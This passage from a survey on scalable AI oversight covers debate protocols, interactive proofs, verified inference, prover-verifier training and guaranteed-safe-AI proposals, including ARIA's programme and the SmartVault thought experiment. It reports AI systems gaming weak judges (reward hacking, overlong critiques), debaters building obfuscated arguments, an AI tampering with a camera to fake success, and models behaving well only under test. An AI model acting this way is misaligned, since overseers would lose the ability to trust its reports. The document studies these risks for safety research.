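| 5 to 6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 7 to 8 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
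| 7 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether 8 is prime. A range of a billion numbers would take 30 rounds.

The judge may need to read very little to check a long computation. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every elementary step, and Bob then gives the number of a step he thinks is wrong. The judge reads that number, the step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of $s$ steps, this takes at most about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 33 bits for a billion steps.

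These results all assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where Alice's error is.

### Random questions in place of an opponent

An interactive proof has a prover but no opponent. The verifier, a fast program, asks the prover questions that depend on random numbers. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, any prover has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier, called the soundness error. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check but cannot question the author about.

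The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Take the function

$$f(x, y) = x + 2xy$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. Prover and verifier calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover states the total, 4, and sends the polynomial $f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 4x$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
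2. The verifier picks a random $x$ from 0 to 100, say 10. The polynomial's value there is 40, so the prover must now show that $f(10,0) + f(10,1) = 40$.
3. The prover sends $f(10,y) = 10 + 20y$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 30, which add up to 40.
4. The verifier picks a random $y$, say 7. The polynomial gives 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The verifier calculates $f(10,7)$ itself, also gets 49, and accepts.

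Now suppose the prover states a total of 5. It can't send 4*x*, because the values at 0 and 1 wouldn't add up to 5, so it has to send something else:

| | True total, 4 | False total, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | 4*x* | 1 + 3*x* |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Its value at *x* = 10 | 40 | 31 |
| Second polynomial | 10 + 20*y* | 10 + 11*y* |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 40 | 31 |
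| Its value at *y* = 7 | 49 | 87 |
| The verifier's own value of *f*(10, 7) | 49 | 49 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The verifier accepts only polynomials of the form *a* + *bx*, and two different ones agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of *x*. For example, the false polynomial 1 + 3*x* agrees with 4*x* only at *x* = 1. A cheating prover goes undetected only if, in one of the two rounds, the verifier picks a value where the false and true polynomials agree. The probability of this is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

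With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes 30 rounds. If each variable appears only to the first power, replacing 101 with a 19-digit prime reduces the soundness error to below 1 in 10¹⁶. The prime must also be larger than any possible total, because totals of 105 and 4, for example, can't be told apart modulo 101.

### What interactive proofs can reach

Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem usually written IP = PSPACE. A single untrusted prover can therefore settle the same problems as two perfect debaters. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. However, the honest prover may need enormous computing power, and the prover must not be able to predict the verifier's random choices.

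A second prover extends what the verifier can check. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that a verifier can check every problem in NEXP, the class in which "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length, by questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other during the questioning. NEXP contains EXPTIME, which includes chess on large boards with no limit on the length of the game, so a verifier could use two provers to check who wins.

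Spot checks can easily miss the one inconsistent entry in a huge chess table. A related method, the probabilistically checkable proof, solves this problem by encoding proofs so that any false proof has errors in many places, just as 1 + 3*x* differs from 4*x* at 100 of 101 points. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) state in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, for any problem in NP, the verifier can make a useful check by reading three random bits of the encoded proof. One check often misses an error, so the verifier repeats it. If each check caught a false proof at least 10% of the time, the probability that 200 checks would all miss it would be below one in a billion. The prover has to commit to the whole encoded proof before it learns which bits the verifier will read.

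Programmers have begun to apply these ideas to exhaustive search. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker (a program that examines every state a system can reach) that proves its results interactively. Like Hurd's chess proofs, it uses binary decision diagrams.

Human judgement is harder to handle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs are false in general when a computation can consult a black box, which gives answers but has no known formula. A lawyer's judgement is such a black box, because nobody can write "a careful lawyer would approve this clause" as a polynomial and evaluate it at *x* = 10. Debate can still work, because the opponent can narrow the dispute to a single clause and ask a lawyer about it.

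### Proofs that a neural network ran as claimed

A customer who pays for answers from a large AI model can't tell whether the company ran a cheaper one instead. If a neural network calculates with whole numbers, its calculations are exactly defined, so the company can prove that a particular network produced the answer.

Such proofs used to be extremely slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses sum-check to prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens. Producing the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Across the models and text lengths Solberg tested, producing the proof took 41 to 50 times as long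 as the run itself.

Anthropic's system FlashProve handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the system takes 71 to 93 times the computing resources the model needs to read the same text. Anthropic proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

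Both systems prove that a whole-number version of the model ran correctly. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof would cover the answers customers receive only if the company served them the whole-number version.

Song instead leaves the model unchanged and proves only random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding errors. If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is low enough even if a company tries 2⁶⁴ times. The method takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the process, or 315 in total. But at these default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

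Software bugs can undermine even a sound protocol. In April 2026 Google published a cryptographic proof that it had designed an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common kind of encryption. The proof did not reveal the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that it had an even better circuit. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

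A proof that a network ran correctly doesn't show that its answer is good. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, such a proof could show that the network advised a left turn, but not that turning left would avoid a collision.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed "self-proving models", which learn to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model can answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes the main limitation, which is that people have to design the verifier and the form of proof for each task.

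In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier as well as the prover. The prover, a large language model, learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that the verifier, a smaller model, could check. It also learned to write convincing wrong solutions, which the verifier learned to detect. This training made the prover's solutions easier to check but left it less accurate than training for correct answers alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

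*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models to avoid this loss. The first learns only to solve problems, and the second rewrites the solutions so they are easy to check, keeping the answers the same. This is promising for solutions that are merely badly written, but not for answers that have no short argument.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

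Debate was supposed to cover those cases, but it works only if Bob knows where Alice's error is. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates they organised between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the secret factors. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose and makes the same claim about each part. The debate will almost certainly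 end at a number that isn't a factor, so Alice will win.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. Bob could tell the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to name a factor means little. They found no such clear sign of difficulty in the physics arguments.

Their method for building such an argument starts with a related statement that is probably true if Alice's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Alice argues that the statement supports her answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

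An honest argument can look just as weak. If it has 100 steps and the judge gives each an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the judge should put the chance that all of them are right at only 37%. Checking a few steps doesn't distinguish the two arguments, because nearly every step is correct in both.

This is a serious problem for answers that depend on exhaustive search. "No other move wins" is false if even one other move wins, just as "this number is prime" is false if the number has even one factor besides 1 and itself. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not change its conclusion.

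### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob looks for a mistake and points to it, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument takes *T* steps, the debaters need time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The number of human judgements stays constant, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

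An endgame table that stores depths would suit this protocol. Alice supplies the table, Bob compares every entry with its neighbours, and the judge looks at one position. This spares the judge almost all the work, but Alice still has to do the entire search and Bob has to read the whole table.

The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. If those judgements vary from person to person, small changes in them must have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Above all, someone must be able to write out the argument in a form people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an argument in this form can be far too long to write out even when the AI's own computation is short.

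*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that Alice write everything out. She divides her claim into a few parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until a person judges the last one. If one of ten parts is false but neither debater knows which, Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice can gain little by challenging these estimates because she can't tell which is badly wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the false part.

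The drawback is that an honest Alice may lose with a correct argument if it is too fragile. To win, she needs a stable argument, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of these favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For the claim that none of 30 other moves wins, ρ is 30, because one mistake anywhere is enough to change the conclusion.

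Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts, and the protocol protects against a dishonest Alice only on average over many questions. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper because it used a faulty definition of stability, a mistake that three of the paper's authors found and corrected. For doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had formalised in Lean the theorem about varying human judgements.

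*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of its parts at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice is lying about the drug, picking one of the studies she calls favourable gives him at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a false statement. After *d* levels, he reaches a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*, and the debaters can repeat the debate until he is likely to have found one. With 99 parts at each of five levels, the full tree has about 9.5 billion statements at the bottom. If ρ is 4, about 5,000 debates are enough to catch Alice 99% of the time.

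This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Debate saves nothing over exhaustive search if an argument can only exclude 30 alternatives one by one at every level, because ρ*ᵈ* is then the size of the whole tree. The limit on other protocols applies when a person has to judge each alternative, but it doesn't rule out a better protocol for chess moves, because the rules of chess are not a black box.

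### Experiments with human and AI judges

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw no other part of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, which made the judge's task easier than in most real disputes.

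Later experiments used written arguments, with mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but didn't reliably help when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments, collecting 507 judgements from non-experts on topics such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other participants heard from a single AI consultant that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

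| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people who read a debate, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is too close to the 50% expected from guessing for an overseer to rely on a single judge. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In most other settings, AI judges gained little from debate.

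Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which AI judges do benefit from debate. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions.

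In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement, so a single criticism may be enough when the judge can check it.

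Training makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because a model can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. As training continued, the judge accepted more solutions while fewer were correct. When the model also learned to play a critic who argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when rewards depended on the true answers.

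In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can leave the critic too little room to explain a complicated error.

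## Guaranteed safe AI: proposals to require proofs about AI actions

The judge in a debate may accept a false argument because nobody found its flaw. Some researchers would rather have AI systems prove that their actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common name and structure. In this framework, an action goes ahead only if a program confirms that the action's effects will stay within agreed limits, or that the risk of exceeding them is low enough. The overseer doesn't need to know how the system chose the action, so the system can be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

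### From a proposed action to a certificate

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, such as a proof, that the action meets the specification according to the world model. Proof-carrying code needs a much simpler world model, because that model only has to describe a computer.

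Suppose a neural network controls a power grid. The numbers in this example are invented. The grid should run at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when power stations supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less. Let *x* be the deviation from 50 hertz. Each second, the network can make a correction *u*, and customers and the weather shift the frequency by an unpredictable amount *w*. The world model is

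$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad |u| \le 0.15, \qquad |w| \le 0.1$$

where $x'$ is the deviation one second later. The specification requires the deviation never to exceed 0.5 hertz in either direction.

Suppose the frequency is 0.38 hertz too high and the network proposes to raise it by another 0.05. The network may have correctly predicted a surge in demand, but under the world model the deviation could reach 0.53, so the verifier rejects the action. If the network proposes to lower the frequency by 0.02 instead, the deviation would end up between 0.26 and 0.46, and the verifier accepts.

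The verifier must also rule out dead ends, where the grid is within its limits but no available correction will keep it there. It can do this with a backup rule that moves the frequency 0.15 hertz towards 50, or all the way if it is closer than that. From any permitted deviation, this rule leaves a deviation of at most 0.35 hertz before the disturbance and 0.45 after it. A safe correction therefore always exists, and by induction the grid can stay within its limits forever. This argument and the calculation for the proposed action together form the certificate. The checker only has to look one step ahead, as with a chess table that records depths.

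A real grid has far too many variables for anyone to write a proof like this by hand. In the 2026 research plan *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests training AI systems to find "neural certificates". The classic model for these is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles. In the example, the size of the deviation works as this quantity because, under the backup rule, it falls by at least 0.05 every second while it is 0.15 or more. For a real grid, an AI system would search for a suitable function, and a small, trusted checker would confirm that it falls where it should. Ammann expects the check to take far less computation than the search, but it may still take a lot, as it did for the small aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues tested.

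### How strong is the guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 4: a model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics |
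| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | 4: formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input | 9: a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |

The highest level for world models uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A verifier at level 10 must produce a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker. They want at least level 8 for strong guarantees, so ordinary testing does not qualify.

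They also argue that an understandable world model may be easier to build than an understandable AI system. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But this comparison favours their approach, because chess has complete, written rules and most of the world does not.

### Hardware that refuses to run unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already proposed something broader in *Provably safe systems*. They wanted a worldwide standard under which powerful computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with safety rules. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would also check proofs before acting. Higher-level rules would govern how people could change these requirements, for example by a vote.

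Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that tries to use AI to design and release a virus. Without a proof that the virus was harmless, the design program would not produce it, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not spread it. Each check protects against a failure of the others. They also expect that most powerful programs would not be neural networks. AI systems would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

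They call this the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model, so it doesn't rule out an attack that uses a physical effect the model leaves out.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

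ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In spring 2025, ARIA funded application teams from organisations including AstraZeneca and several universities (*March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). One team planned to use PRISM, a tool that analyses models involving chance, to check AI systems that manage business processes (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA also offered £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

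It dropped that part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains the wider change of plan by saying that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by helping AI systems produce verified software. Power grids and supply chains remain possible later uses.

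Results from physical applications are modest so far. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team is still working with companies to build and test systems. On the theoretical side, a University of Birmingham project is developing supermartingale certificates, which extend Lyapunov functions to systems that involve chance (ARIA's *Funded projects*). Such a certificate can be a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. If it starts at 0.001 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001.

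The evidence for verified software is better, though much of it predates the programme. An earlier US project, HACMS, put formally verified software into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. The main obstacle was the amount of work required. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. That is about 340 lines per person per year.

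ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make such work practical at scale. By early December 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call set out eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent testers with full access to the team's work attack the component for a week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA planned for the first projects to start in September, so there has been little time for results.

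### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics mostly accept that proofs work for software but doubt that they can cover physical and social effects. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but this didn't prove that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

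Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms, which Dickson regards as close to the limit of the field. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its harm. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise thinks some of the proposed biological guarantees would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

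A commenter on Dickson's post objected that proving a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a whole body. This is true for a fixed list of sequences, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose screening out any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or toxic chemical, and Dickson's criticism applies fully to that.

People are hard to predict too, but a model can allow for everything they might do without assigning probabilities. The grid model does this by letting *w* take any value up to 0.1. This approach works if the system can tolerate the worst case. It is much less useful for a chatbot, because somebody could misuse almost any answer, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them.

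Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this gives 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and only about 7% for a 30-day month. A short time limit therefore makes a guarantee stronger, but renewing the guarantee every hour doesn't reduce the total risk unless someone checks and improves the model between renewals. Someone also has to estimate ε, and past data may be a poor guide if an attacker is looking for the model's weaknesses.

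Two more general objections are weaker. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and a specification can require the system to stay within them. The other objection comes from a theorem in computability theory. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* recounts that popular reports took it to mean that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. Such theorems rule out a program that correctly judges every possible AI system, but a verifier doesn't have to judge every system correctly, because it can reject any that comes without a proof.

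### Omissions, attacks and a safe fallback

A good world model doesn't make up for an incomplete specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has no agreed boundary and that measurable substitutes can fail once a system optimises for them. A grid controller might keep the frequency within its limits by repeatedly cutting power to the same town, and the specification above would allow it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions.

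Attackers can also use methods the proof doesn't cover. ARIA's cybersecurity call excludes attacks that trick staff, exploit incorrect settings, compromise suppliers or measure physical signals from a device. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind of attack the call covers. Even for those attacks, it warns that the specification may be incomplete and the assumptions may fail in use, so it pays people to attack the verified components.

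Dickson also asks how a customer can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to build hardware that detects tampering, but someone would still have to inspect it. Systems like Solberg's can prove that a particular network produced an answer, so Dickson's view that the problem is hopeless for a chatbot on a distant server now seems too pessimistic.

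The most practical response to modelling errors is to monitor for them. If the grid's frequency changes by 0.3 hertz in a second while the network's correction is zero, the model is wrong, because it allows a change of at most 0.1. A monitor can then switch control from the network to a backup. But the backup must not rely on the same mistaken model. If disturbances can reach 0.2 hertz, the backup rule can no longer guarantee the limit, and the operators might have to disconnect some customers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a trustworthy way to reach a safe state because switching off its controller would be dangerous.

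### The SmartVault

A monitor's judgments depend on the accuracy of its sensors. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that controls the many devices in the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted image people would approve of. People judge only the image because the sequences are often too complicated to follow. A plan that lets a thief escape but makes the camera show a diamond can therefore get the same approval as a plan that stops the thief.

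Adding a certificate doesn't solve this if the specification refers to the image. Suppose the verifier proves that

$$\text{for every state } s' \text{ that the plan can lead to, } \operatorname{camera}(s') \text{ shows the diamond}$$

The owner wants the diamond to be in the vault in every such state. The proof implies this only if the camera still works properly, so if a plan tampers with the camera, the proof can be correct even though the diamond is gone. Similarly, if the grid's network could adjust the frequency meter, a proof that the reading stays within 0.5 hertz would not protect the grid.

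The specification could instead be about the diamond itself, since Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows specifications to refer to things that nobody observes directly. The world model must then represent where the diamond is and every relevant way of deceiving the camera. If people write the model, they may overlook a trick that the AI system finds. If a computer learns the model from camera footage, the model may predict images perfectly without containing any part that people can identify as the diamond's location.

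Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter" to answer questions using the information inside the prediction model. People would train it on simple scenes in which they know whether the diamond is there. The intended reporter translates the model's information into human terms, but the same training could produce one that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in the simple scenes, so the training data can't distinguish them. After sophisticated tampering, only the intended reporter would say that the diamond is missing. A specification that uses a neural network to recognise "the diamond is in the vault" has the same problem, even if every later step of the proof is correct.

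More cameras would make deception harder. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but don't want to depend on them, because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault's own AI. A run-time monitor doesn't remove the problem either, because false readings that agree with one another and with the world model would not trigger an alarm.

### What to do without a certificate

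When nobody can supply a meaningful certificate, the overseer can refuse the action, restrict the system, test it or rely on the system's track record. Refusing makes most sense if a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm. The owner of the diamond could reject every plan that nobody understands and use an ordinary lock. But this rules out good actions as well as bad ones, and Christiano and colleagues worry that if incomprehensible plans work well, there will be strong incentives to use them. Refusal also requires someone with the authority to impose it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a UK parliamentary report on AI safety, lists the power to stop AI systems among the gaps in regulation.

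Restricting the system can preserve some of the benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that works only in a certain place, expires after a set time or has a remote off switch. They also describe an AI system that can interact only with a theorem prover. Proving that such limits hold is much easier than proving that every action within them is good. But the limits can also prevent useful work. Sankar and colleagues' ban on changing records made many ordinary customer-service tasks impossible.

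Testing is useful when failures are fairly common and the tests resemble real use. If failures occur independently, a self-driving car would need to travel about three million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles without a test driver needing to intervene would make such a rate probable, but this is too optimistic, because a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing that test without one. Tests can also miss what determined users will try. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet people found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

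A record of past performance avoids some of these problems because it comes from real use, including situations that testers didn't anticipate. It is most informative when a system makes many similar decisions and mistakes come to light quickly, as with short-term forecasts of electricity demand. It is less informative when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so a good safety record from the early years might not last. The overseer also needs to find out what actually happened, because a record based on the SmartVault's camera would count every undetected theft as a success.
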